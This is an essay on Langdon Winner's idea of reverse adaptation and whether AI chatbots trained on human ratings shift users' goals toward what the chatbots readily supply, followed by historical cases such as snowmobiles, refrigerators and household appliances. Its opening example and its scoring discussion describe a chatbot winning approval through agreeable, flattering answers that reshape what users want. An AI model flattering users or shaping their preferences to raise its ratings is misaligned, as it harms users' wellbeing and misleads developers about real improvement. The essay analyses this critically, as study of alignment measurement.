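# Reverse adaptation: whether human goals shift toward what AI systems can deliver

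## What reverse adaptation means and why it matters for AI alignment

Reverse adaptation happens when people change what they want to suit the technology they have. For example, a woman unsure whether to leave her job would once have rung a friend, because she wanted the opinion of somebody who knew her and might say she was being unfair to her boss. But the friend is often busy, so she starts asking a chatbot, which replies at once and mostly agrees with her. After a year, she finds the friend slow and a little harsh. She now thinks a good answer is a quick and agreeable one, which is what the chatbot supplies.

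The political theorist Langdon Winner named reverse adaptation in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and defined it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He had telephone networks and speed-reading courses in mind. The idea matters for AI alignment because the companies that build AI systems try to make them serve what people want. If the systems also change what people want, it becomes hard to say whether the companies are succeeding. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) cites Winner in discussing AI, noting his view that powerful tools tempt people to adapt their ends to their means.

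### What alignment aims at

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really desire. Researchers roughly agree on this general aim, but their definitions of alignment differ. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing.

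Much of the disagreement is about the alignment target, meaning whatever the system ought to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates several candidates that people tend to conflate, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system that follows instructions does what the user typed, which can go wrong as King Midas's wish did. One that follows intentions works out what the user meant. A preference ranks particular options, such as this reply over that one, while a value is a lasting standard, such as honesty between friends, for judging many options. Gabriel and Ghazavi object to stopping at instructions, intentions or preferences because all of them can be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

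Aligning AI with values is also difficult because people disagree about them. Gabriel proposes looking for fair moral principles rather than true ones, meaning principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. On this view, a system is aligned if it follows principles produced by a fair process. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, grants that this is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says the problem then becomes how to define a fair process.

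Developers mix these targets in practice. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them and the user's long-term wellbeing. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and accepts a user's reliance on Claude where the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. By this standard, a chatbot that displaced the woman's friend by agreeing with her has probably failed, even if she rates it highly.

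### How developers measure the target

Developers can't observe people's values directly, so they train and test AI systems against data they can collect. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF (described in Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these marks to predict which answer people will pick. Developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model. This process loses much of the detail in people's judgments. In its early work, for example, Anthropic gave annotators eight grades of preference to choose from, then reduced each mark to a win or loss for training.

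Many of the annotators are paid professionals working from detailed instructions. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. Companies also gather judgments from ordinary users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two answers side by side. AI models now make some of the comparisons that people used to. The largest public collections are big by the standards of opinion research. For example, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

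Each preference label records what one person preferred on one day. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point out that the labels do not update themselves once the model is in use, so the model keeps optimizing for a "static snapshot of preferences" while its users change. Developers do buy new labels, but these come from people who have by then been using the product.

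Annotators can also choose only among the answers they are shown. As Lambert notes, the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. When they sampled answers in the usual way from 21 models, on average only 15% of the four-answer sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, including religious ones. A grieving believer who would have liked a reply that spoke to her faith picks the best secular one. The data then show a preference for what the models supply, just as they would under reverse adaptation, even though her goals have not changed.

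A more basic doubt is whether annotators' marks are preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up an answer on the spot. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### Why a better score can mislead

Suppose a company asks 100 users each January whether they approve of its chatbot's answers to personal questions. Forty users like the chatbot's agreeable answers and sixty want franker ones, so approval is 40%. The company changes nothing, but by the next January thirty of the sixty have got used to agreeable answers and come to want them, and approval is 70%. A second company also goes from 40% to 70%, but it does so by making its chatbot franker with the users who want frankness, and what those users want doesn't change.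 Both companies report the same gain, but only the second has built a better system by the standards its users began with.

The bookkeeping is simple. Write A(b, v) for the share of people with values v who approve of behaviour b, and use 0 for the first January and 1 for the second. Then

A(b₁, v₁) − A(b₀, v₀) = [A(b₁, v₁) − A(b₀, v₁)] + [A(b₀, v₁) − A(b₀, v₀)]

The first bracket is how much the system improved, as judged by today's users. The second is how much the users changed, measured by the change in their reaction to the old answers. The brackets are 0 and 30 for the first company, and 30 and 0 for the second. If either company compares this year's score with last year's, it sees only the sum, 30.

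To measure the second bracket, a company would have to store last year's answers and ask this year's users to judge them. Developers usually collect fresh comparisons of the newest model's answers instead, because, Lambert explains, those are the most useful for training it. Testing the new model against the old one doesn't help much either, because it isolates the first bracket and does so only by today's standards. If users have come to like flattery, a more flattering model will win, even though the same users might have called it worse a year earlier.

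Even a company that took the extra step would have trouble interpreting the result. Its users might have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, so it would need a comparison group of people who had not used the chatbot. It would also have to allow for inconsistency in people's answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, and across 75 comparisons they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Their values are unlikely to have changed that quickly. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the company would have to distinguish any real change from about this much inconsistency.

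Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. Großmann calls the underlying process "performative target shift", in which a system's actions change the values people later use to judge it. This process can also reinforce itself. If the company retrains on its second January's ratings, the next chatbot will be more agreeable still, and its users will have even less occasion to want anything else.

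Choosing a different alignment target may not avoid this problem. Aligning to instructions clearly would not, since people learn to ask for what they know they will get. Values probably change more slowly than preferences, which offers some protection, but developers who infer values from the same ratings face the same problem. A fair process looks more promising, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that agreement on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place, and reverse adaptation could well be one of them. Even a fair vote among people whose goals have already shifted will tend to ratify the shift. Anthropic's test of what a user would endorse on reflection has a similar problem, because the woman may already have come to prefer the chatbot by the time she reflects.

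### Changes that resemble reverse adaptation

AI affects people in other ways that are easy to mistake for this one, and the evidence for them does not automatically carry over.

Persuasion moves someone toward a particular opinion. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which short dialogues with an AI reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Those participants changed their minds about what was true, but not necessarily about what they wanted. Reverse adaptation is a change in what people want, and it requires no message. The chatbot in the opening example never argued that quick answers were better than a friend's advice.

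A programmer who has let a chatbot write all their code for two years may no longer be able to write it unaided. This loss of skill can leave the programmer's goal unchanged, which may still be code that works. Askell and colleagues see nothing wrong with such reliance in someone who only wants the code, but treat it differently in someone who has said they want to get better at programming. Losing the skill can also lead to a change in goals, if the programmer stops caring about the craft.

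Ordinary learning is the hardest to distinguish from reverse adaptation, because it can also start with a tool. Someone buys a bicycle to save on bus fares and finds that they love cycling. The bicycle has changed their goals, and hardly anyone would object. Kanwal and Tran draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people discover their goals as they act and revise them as they see what happens. If Dewey was right, the means people use routinely change their goals in a healthy life, so such a change is not in itself cause for alarm.

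Value lock-in is close to the opposite problem, in which people's values freeze when they ought to respond to reasons or circumstances. For example, an assistant learns that its 25-year-old user puts work first, and keeps arranging the user's weeks on that basis after the user has a child. Tomašev and colleagues simulate a population whose assistants each pull their user toward a record of what that user used to value. Their results count against the most obvious remedy for reverse adaptation, which is to keep the old ratings permanently. That would stop a system from following preferences it had itself influenced, but it would also tie people to ends they had good reason to leave. The researchers acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish adaptive change from harmful change.

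### Two questions, and the evidence for each

The question about AI is therefore whether people's goals are shifting toward what AI supplies easily, and whether that shift is objectionable. "Drift" here means an objectionable shift, one toward what AI supplies easily that people would not accept if they understood its cause. A genuine preference change rests on reasons or experience, and people still accept it once they know how it came about, though philosophers dispute the exact criteria. The woman with the chatbot could be a case of either. She has genuinely changed her mind if, for example, she has concluded that her friend's harshness was mostly bad temper and would still think so after learning that training on ratings can favour agreeable replies. If learning this would dismay her, the change is drift.

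The evidence on the first part comes in several kinds, which are best considered separately because they have different weaknesses. Historical cases can track ends and means over decades, but they rarely have a comparison group. Formal models show what would happen under stated assumptions, which may not hold. A randomized experiment can show that an AI system caused a change, at least while the experiment ran. Repeatedly asking the same people the same question measures how much their answers vary anyway. Usage records cover what very large numbers of people do with AI, but not what they would have wanted without it. The second part also requires a standard for telling a good change of mind from a bad one, which the data do not provide.

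## Winner's account of how means reshape ends

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner argues that the "straight-line notion of means and ends" is the exception in modern life. On this common view of tools, a person starts with a goal, picks a tool to achieve it and judges the result by that goal. For example, a man who wants a shelf chooses a drill, puts up the shelf and checks that it holds his books.

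His main reason is that hardly anyone takes part in the full sequence, from setting the goal to judging the result. Winner reserves the word "use" for taking part in all of it, and he calls accepting and enjoying the result "utilization". By this definition a household utilizes the electricity system but does not use it, since nobody in the house chose the system's goals, designed it or helps to run it. Winner thinks most people are in this position with most of what they depend on.

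*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the same idea to chatbots, describing consumers as passive receivers who must fit their ends to a system they did not design. This description fits electricity better than chatbots, because chatbot users state an end each time they type and can reject the answer and ask again. But users have no say in what the developer trained the chatbot to do well. Hila also acknowledges that people can use AI to get more of what they already want.

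### How a person's ends change

Winner begins with people who work inside technical systems, in jobs that demand speed, accuracy and efficiency. He accepts those standards at work, but he claims that people who live by them all day start applying them to leisure, learning and conversation, where they would once have found them out of place. One of his examples is the popularity of speed-reading courses such as Evelyn Wood's. Nietzsche told readers to take a walk and think over what they had read, but a reader who is counting words per minute has no reason to do that.

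The sociologist Robert K. Merton had also noticed this tendency. In a remark quoted by Mars Hill Audio, he said that technique turns means into ends, so that know-how "takes on an ultimate value". Decades later, Winner (2021) complained in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* that innovation had become "the central goal and obsession" for much of the public, and that scholars of technology often encouraged this.

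Winner offers two explanations for why the standards of work take hold elsewhere. One is psychological and comes from Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans. Keniston thought society demanded so much problem-solving and self-control that this side of the personality came to dominate play, fantasy and feeling. The other explanation concerns how institutions make decisions. If a school board has to choose between two reading programmes on cost per pupil and test scores, for example, it will probably never discuss what reading is for.

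This part of the account has the weakest evidence. If standards spill over from work, people in highly technical jobs should apply them at home more than other people do, and Winner makes no such comparison. He says the change is not inevitable, but adds that he can hardly imagine how things could go otherwise in the long run.

A person's ends can also narrow to fit a particular instrument. The desire to move about becomes the desire for a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Each of these wants leads to others. A car, for example, needs roads and fuel. Winner remarks that each time he switches on his electric typewriter, he votes for everything the power company Consolidated Edison does.

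Winner treats two different situations as one. Suppose a commuter says she needs a car because her job is twelve miles away and there is no bus. If the town starts a good bus service, she sells the car, because all she ever wanted was to get to work. Her neighbour can take the same bus but keeps his car, because he has come to want to own and drive one. Only his ends have changed. Before the bus arrived, though, both would have told a survey that they needed a car, and both would have been counted as car owners.

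Measurement can also change ends. Any test measures some things and misses others, and people who depend on the score adjust to what it measures. Winner's example is the College Board, whose exams American students take for university admission. In the 1970s computers scored the multiple-choice answers, so the basic test could not assess writing. Students spent much of their last school year practising for it. In January 1976 Albert Sims, a vice-president of the Board, told the *New York Times* that teachers were saying that unless the Board tested writing, "writing won't be valued in the schools".

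The example is good because nobody involved wanted pupils to write badly. But Winner reports what teachers feared and gives no figures on how well pupils wrote before and after. It is also unclear whether the teachers had stopped caring about writing or still cared but had no time for it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's later notion of value capture applies only if they had stopped caring. The same question arises for the ratings that developers use to train chatbots, because those ratings also leave a great deal out.

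### How large systems adjust ends to themselves

Winner's larger claim concerns organizations such as railways, power companies and defence departments. He calls them systems, a term that covers the people in them as well as the machinery. He argues that a large system ties up money and labour for years and depends on suppliers, customers and governments that its managers do not control. A failure by any of them could bring the system to a halt. The managers therefore plan, which means bringing as many of these outside factors as they can under their control. The public's purposes are one such factor. People might stop wanting what the system provides, and managers have the same reason to reduce that risk as they do the risk of an unreliable supplier.

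Winner lists five patterns that this can take.

- **Controlling markets.** Here he relies on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who described how large firms buy up their suppliers, dictate prices to smaller companies and sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's cases included General Motors and U.S. Steel.
- **Controlling politics.** Railways, oil companies and utilities have often dominated the agencies that regulate them. Winner mentions Standard Oil spending millions to fight laws against pollution, and thinks that public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers supply the best examples of all.
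- **Finding a mission.** After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft and voyages to Mars, Venus and Jupiter. Winner says the underlying argument was always that the country must not break up the team.
- **Propagating needs.** Firms use advertising, product design and promotion to get people to want what the firms are ready to sell. His examples of the resulting needs include automatic garage door openers and extra-dry deodorant.
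- **Finding a crisis.** Officials announce a threat or a shortage that only a bigger system can meet. When interest in new weapons flagged, Winner says, the Department of Defense could always produce intelligence of a "gap" in just that area.

The patterns can combine. Power companies of the time spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis. Winner calls this "double reverse adaptation".

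The word "ends" covers different things in this list. When NASA's managers persuade Congress to pay for a shuttle, a public body has adopted a new goal, but the average taxpayer may want the same things as before. The same is true when Lockheed bribes Dutch and Japanese officials to buy its aircraft, another of Winner's examples. A firm that corners a market changes what people can get, which may in time change what they want, though Winner doesn't discuss that step. Only the propagation of needs acts directly on what individuals want. Evidence that AI companies influence legislation or dominate a market would therefore fit two of Winner's patterns without showing that anyone's values had changed.

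### What Winner took from Ellul, Marcuse and Galbraith

Winner acknowledges that most of his material came from other writers. He took from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul the idea that a society loses sight of its ends just as its means become powerful. People assume they already know what happiness or justice is, so they stop discussing it and put their effort into finding the most efficient method. Ellul thought this left no real choice, because anyone comparing two techniques would take the more efficient one, as a machine could. Winner found this unsettling and useful but distrusted Ellul's method. He calls Ellul the most notorious of the reductionists because Ellul stretched the concept of technique until no example could count against it.

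The philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that an advanced society needs little force to make people comply, because it gives them security, leisure and goods in return for meeting its standards. In his view, people exercise their freedom by choosing what to buy, and their free choices together create demand for whatever industry is best able to produce.

Winner took the economic part of his argument from Galbraith. *The New Industrial State* (1967) contrasts two accounts of who directs production, both summarized in *The Economics of John Kenneth Galbraith*. In the textbooks' "accepted sequence", consumers decide what they want and firms supply it. In Galbraith's "revised sequence", large corporations manage the demand for their own products.

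Winner breaks with this tradition, and with Ellul above all, over centralization. Ellul expected technical systems to keep joining up until the state coordinated them all. For example, separate electricity networks cost more to run, so engineers press to connect them, and he thought the same pressure would work on the whole economy. Winner agrees that the pressure exists but thinks centralization stalls before the state coordinates everything. By the time a country has a handful of giant systems, the people who run each one have the motive and the power to resist a central authority. They may go to the state for subsidies and favourable laws without giving up control of their affairs.

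Winner also doubts that reverse adaptation needs a ruling class of experts. A senator who votes for a new bomber to protect jobs at home contributes to it, and so does a voter who wants the lights to stay on. Galbraith had stressed the power of the "technostructure", the specialists inside large corporations. Winner thinks people inside and outside that group respond to essentially the same pressures, so it matters little who holds office.

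### Whether the resulting needs are people's own

Winner rejects the phrase "false needs", which critics of consumer society often use for the needs that advertising creates. To someone who says they must have a garage door opener, the need is as real as any other. He calls such needs "not autonomous" because they exist largely to suit a system outside the person.

He then raises the objection that people's needs always depend on what is available and what those around them want. Nobody in 1800 needed a telephone, for example. If this dependence were enough to make a need suspect, almost every need would be suspect.

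Economists had already debated whether production creates the wants it satisfies. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that nobody can defend production by saying that it satisfies wants if it also creates them. He said production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising. He compared anyone who praised such production to an onlooker applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that it is turning itself. Because these wants could not be very urgent, he concluded that more output need not make an affluent society better off.

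Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted Galbraith's premise but denied that the conclusion followed. Hayek wrote that perhaps only food, shelter and sex are innate wants, and that people learn the rest from one another. No one would long for novels if no one had ever written any, but that does not make literature worthless.

This argument is weaker against Winner than against Galbraith, because Winner never says that the needs are unimportant. He worries about the loss of an outside check. Suppose a power company defends a new power station by pointing to rising demand, after spending years advertising electric heaters. Even if customers love the heaters and benefit from them, the company helped create the demand, so it cannot cite that demand as the public's independent judgment. A chatbot's rising approval score can mislead in the same way if the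 chatbot has helped shape what its users want.

Another of Hayek's arguments is harder for Winner to answer. He said no producer can determine what people want, because each is only one influence among many. Rival firms try to steer people toward other choices, and the example of other consumers influences them more than any single firm does. Hayek granted that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could decide what its customers will want. So the dispute is about how much influence producers have in practice.

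Winner's reply to the objection is also about degree. He accepts that needs have always depended on their surroundings, but says that the deliberate, planned stimulation of need is now far greater than in any earlier period. He gives no measurements. In a later edition, Galbraith put American advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, but admitted that not all of it went toward creating wants. Spending also reflects how hard firms try to sell rather than how much demand they create, since two soap makers can spend millions taking customers from each other without anyone wanting more soap.

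Winner also weakens his case by conceding that other cultures have been just as effective at suppressing needs, for religious or practical reasons. If so, modern advertising may differ from older ways of managing desire mainly by stirring up wants that a monastery would have discouraged. That could still be worth worrying about, but it does not support the claim that people's needs were once more their own.

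### Adaptation that nobody planned

Even if Winner is right about advertising, his reply doesn't cover some of his own best examples. The College Board ran no campaign against writing, and nobody had to persuade office workers to hurry through their evenings. If needs are objectionable only to the extent that deliberate manipulation produced them, these changes are not objectionable, but Winner plainly thinks they are.

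Elsewhere in *Autonomous Technology* he describes this sort of change, drawing on Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area in the 1960s for fishing trips. Herders saw that it would make their work faster and bought their own. They could now round up the animals in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer tame. The animals went wild and bore fewer young, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. The herders had been near equals, but now many families could not afford the machines and fuel, so they sold their stock and dropped out of herding, while others prospered. The cash economy also brought new needs for washing machines, telephones and chain saws.

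The herders chose to use snowmobiles, and the other changes followed without anyone choosing them. Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture alone explained the outcome, and he stressed the importance of individual differences. Winner distinguishes a choice from an "adaptive response" to existing conditions. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make his reply about manipulation convincing. A Skolt family who want a telephone want it for ordinary reasons, and Hayek would say that they have learned about a good thing from their neighbours.

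Hila describes how AI could produce a similar result. Each user decides whether to check a chatbot's work or accept it, and accepting it saves time. If most people stop checking, shared standards of accuracy fall, and a person who keeps checking spends the extra time but can't restore those standards alone. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off, and argues that institutions with firmer norms could prevent it. The model shows how this decline could happen without anyone planning it, but not that it has happened.

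A chatbot trained on ratings falls between advertising and the snowmobile. The developer deliberately seeks users' approval, perhaps with great effort, but may neither plan nor foresee how their tastes will change. The question of how much manipulation took place therefore has no clear answer.

The objection to unplanned adaptation therefore has to rest on something else. Winner hints at one possibility when he discusses politics, which is that the people affected never had a chance to consider the change. Democratic theory expects people to see that a change threatens them, organize and argue against it, but with new technology they often find out only after the effects have taken hold. Another possibility is the test for drift, which asks whether people would accept the change once they knew its cause. The same question arises for what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people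 form by coming to want only what they can get. Neither test requires a manipulator. Under either one, the Skolt family's telephone could be acceptable while a chatbot that had made its users impatient with their friends was still open to objection.

### Winner's limits and the test he left undone

Winner claims less than his tone suggests. He writes of consumers whipped up to a state near mass hysteria, but he also says that the five patterns are not universal. Sometimes a system does serve the purpose people gave it, and sometimes this mixes with reverse adaptation. He also doesn't think reverse adaptation is inherently wrong. He objects that it does not match how people normally talk about tools, so they keep expecting control they lack. His term is therefore broader than drift, which covers only objectionable changes. Sociologists who hold that social groups decide a technology's purpose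 later attacked his whole approach, though his account already allows for people's purposes to prevail.

Winner also suggests that a researcher could test the idea by working out how much of the United States federal budget, or of consumers' yearly spending, reflects the ordinary picture of tools and how much reflects reverse adaptation. He calls it important to find out which picture fits reality better, but says that running such tests is not his purpose and continues with the theory.

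Anyone who tried this test would have to sort spending by the motive behind it. Congress may buy a fighter aircraft partly because the air force needs it and partly because Los Angeles needs the jobs, but the budget records a single sum. Household spending is no easier to sort, since a commuter who needs a car because there is no bus pays the same price as a neighbour who has come to love driving. The researcher would need evidence of what each person wanted before, or of what they would choose if the alternatives improved. Without that evidence, the result would mostly reflect how the researcher chose to classify the spending.

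Winner's book also makes a much smaller proposal, which he called epistemological Luddism, to unplug a technical system for a while and learn from its absence. Nordmann (2021), in *Epistemological Luddism*, quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner describes people giving up an important piece of technology for a week or a month to see "what problems and possibilities come into view". Over the years he had asked his students to disconnect for one week from something they relied on and write down what happened. The exercise is flawed as an experiment because the students knew its purpose, there was no comparison group, and a week is short compared with the years it took to form their habits. But it changes what is available to a person and lets researchers observe what the person then wants, which a count of dollars cannot do. If the woman who had come to prefer her chatbot gave it up for a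 month and went back to ringing her friend, she might find that she had missed her friend's frankness, or that she really did prefer the chatbot.

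## What the history of technology shows, and the case against determinism

Critics have often read Winner as a technological determinist, someone who believes that technology develops by its own logic and society changes to fit it. If determinism were true, it would make little sense to ask who was responsible for a change in what people want, because the change would have happened anyway.

Most scholars of technology now reject determinism, but it is still common in public discussion of AI. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary gives the example of a video lecture by the US senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders treats AI as a force acting on society from outside, and proposes ways for people to cope with it, such as a 32-hour working week. Zachary thinks nearly every influential American who talks about AI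 does the same, including the computer scientists who know it best.

### Strong and weak determinism

Determinism claims both that technology follows a path of its own and that society changes to fit the technology it has. Someone can accept the second claim and reject the first. For example, a government might freely choose to build motorways instead of railways, and twenty years later the motorways might have changed where people live and how they expect to spend their weekends.

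The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended a moderate version of both claims. He began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner believed that the technology of production develops in a rough order, so that no society could reach the steam-mill without first mastering the hand-mill. He admitted that he had evidence for this but not proof. He pointed out that different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Both knowledge and skill limit what people can build. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton understood steam well enough, but they struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder.

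On the second claim, he argued that each technology needs a particular kind of workforce. Craftsmen using medieval tools could work at home and choose their hours, but a steam-powered factory needed everyone there when the machinery was running. He was more cautious about technology's effect on the rest of society, because the Soviet Union used much the same machines as capitalist countries under a very different political system. He also quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who mocked engineers for saying that the typewriter brought women into offices, when Japanese offices employed women and had hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settled on a "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James, in which technology and society act on each other. He thought technology looked most like an outside force when it was changing fast and public control over it was weak.

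Heilbroner's argument doesn't extend to values, because he deliberately left out how machines affect people's attitudes. A factory can make its workers arrive on time without making them care about punctuality.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of determinism in a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994). On the strictest account, which he called nomological, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, whatever people believe or want. On the normative account, technology seems to run itself because people have come to judge everything by efficiency, although they could in principle stop. The third account is only that technology has effects nobody intended. Bimber thought only the nomological account should be called determinism.

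Historians who refute strict (nomological) determinism have not thereby refuted Winner's account of reverse adaptation, which doesn't depend on it. The speed-readers he describes apply a standard of efficiency that they could give up, and the Skolt Sámi herders did not foresee what snowmobiles would do to them.

### How social groups decide what a technology is for

The main alternative to determinism came from the sociology of science, where sociologists had decided to explain true and false scientific beliefs in the same way. They would look for social causes to explain why some physicists had believed in N-rays, which do not exist. They would do the same for X-rays, instead of saying that physicists accepted X-rays because they exist. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, extended this approach to machines. On their view, a historian can't explain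 a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people disagree about what working means.

Pinch and Bijker's best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard model was the Ordinary, which had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little frightening, while many women and older men thought it was unsafe. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility", meaning that different groups understand the same object differently. The disagreement ends in "closure", when one design comes to seem obvious. In the last step of their method, the researcher links that outcome to the wider society.

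The air-filled tyre shows how closure can happen. According to the lecture notes *The Social Construction*, John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it. Many thought it ugly, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. They changed their minds when the tyre turned out to be faster. By about 1898, cyclists took for granted that a bicycle had air tyres and a diamond-shaped frame.

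This story is good evidence against the idea that technology follows a path of its own, because the tyre caught on for a reason its inventor did not have in mind. It is weaker evidence about whether people's goals change, because the sporting cyclists had always wanted speed and the tyre was a new way to get it. The groups also could not settle everything by negotiation, since no agreement among them would have made a slower tyre win races.

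MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *The social shaping of technology*, collected studies that challenge the assumption that people can welcome or protest technological change but not fundamentally alter it. The first edition (1985) included historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's essay on why American refrigerators hum. In the 1920s, households could choose between electric refrigerators, which had noisy compressors, and gas refrigerators, which had no moving parts and were silent. Cowan argued that the electric kind won largely because General Electric and other large firms had the money to develop and promote it. General Electric also gained from greater electricity use because it sold equipment to power companies.

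Cowan's history of the refrigerator shows that powerful firms can choose which machine people get. But that choice didn't change the goal, since families wanted cold milk whether their refrigerator ran on gas or electricity.

### Winner's reply to the sociologists

Winner responded in a 1993 article, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. The "black box" is a technology that people treat as a finished thing without asking how it came to be that way. Winner granted that the sociologists had opened it by describing its origins in useful detail, but he complained that they had little to say about how the finished technology affected people's sense of themselves, their communities or the distribution of power.

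He also objected to how they chose which groups to study. A researcher who follows the people arguing over a design will miss anyone who had no say in it. His earlier essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980), describes a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onward. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. A history of the design could leave out most of those growers and pickers, because they took no part in designing the machine.

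Winner also complained that the sociologists ignored deeper economic and cultural patterns and refused to say whether any outcome was good or bad. Some sympathetic scholars partly agreed about the patterns. In *The social construction of technology*, Klein and Kleinman proposed adding ideas from political economy to explain why some groups have more influence than others. The philosopher Philip Brey (2003) thought that theorists of modern society wrote about technology too abstractly to examine it in detail, while students of technology examined it in detail but treated the surrounding society as a vague background.

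The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Winner had already called theories of technology's social origins a needed correction to naive determinism, and he offered his own approach as an addition to them. Brey (2005) reports that scholars of technology generally agree that new devices often change people's behaviour, attitudes and beliefs. The sociologists mostly explain why one design beat another, whereas Winner asks what happened to people afterward. A historical case must cover both to test reverse adaptation.

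### Household appliances and cleaner homes

Between 1920 and 1960, American homes acquired gas and electric stoves, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators. Housewives did not get the leisure advertisers had promised. Joann Vanek compared old and new time-use surveys in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) and found that women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. They even spent more time on laundry, although most of them now had a washing machine.

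*The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (Cowan, 1976) attributes this partly to the loss of servants. Their number fell from about 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.4 million in 1920, while the number of households rose by four million. *More Work for Mother* (Cowan, 1985) adds that the machines mostly replaced work that men, children and servants used to do. By 1950, a housewife working alone could keep her home as clean and comfortable as a middle-class woman in 1850 could with three or four servants.

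Cowan also believed that the standard of cleanliness had risen. A home had once been respectable if it was reasonably clean, given how hard cleaning was. Between the wars, magazines began telling women that housework expressed their love for their families, and that they should be ashamed of grey-looking sheets or a germ-ridden bathroom. Makers of soap and appliances paid for much of this advice. If women came to share the new standard because machines had made it attainable, that would be a clear case of reverse adaptation.

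Time diaries alone cannot show whether a technology changed what people want. Suppose a family of five washes ten shirts a week by hand, at twelve minutes a shirt. A machine cuts the work to six minutes a shirt, and the family starts washing twenty, so their diary shows two hours of laundry a week both before and after. They may have always wanted more clean shirts but found washing them too much trouble, in which case only the effort per shirt has changed. Or they may have been content with two shirts each a week and now feel ashamed to wear one twice, in which case their wants have changed too.

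The economist Valerie Ramey also cast doubt on the figures in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), which corrected the early diary studies for the fact that the women who kept the diaries were not typical. She estimated that women of prime working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005. Men's housework rose by thirteen hours a week between 1900 and 2005. So the appliances may have saved women some time, though six hours a week is a small saving for such a large change in equipment.

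Comparing households at a single date produces a similar puzzle. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman found in *Appliances and their Impact* (2004) that Australian women with more appliances at home rarely did less housework. But a family with a lot of washing has more reason to buy a dryer, so the washing rather than the dryer may have kept the hours up.

People may also have adopted the higher standard because they learned that microbes cause disease. In *The Gospel of Germs* (1998), the historian Nancy Tomes describes how doctors, public health reformers and home economics teachers began spreading this knowledge in the late nineteenth century, well before most homes had a washing machine. They exaggerated some dangers, but a mother who boiled bottles because she had heard about bacteria had a good reason to change her standard. Easier cleaning and better knowledge together could account for much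 of what Cowan observed. The shame over grey sheets is harder to explain this way and is the strongest case for reverse adaptation, although advertisements are better evidence of what soap makers wanted women to feel than of what women felt.

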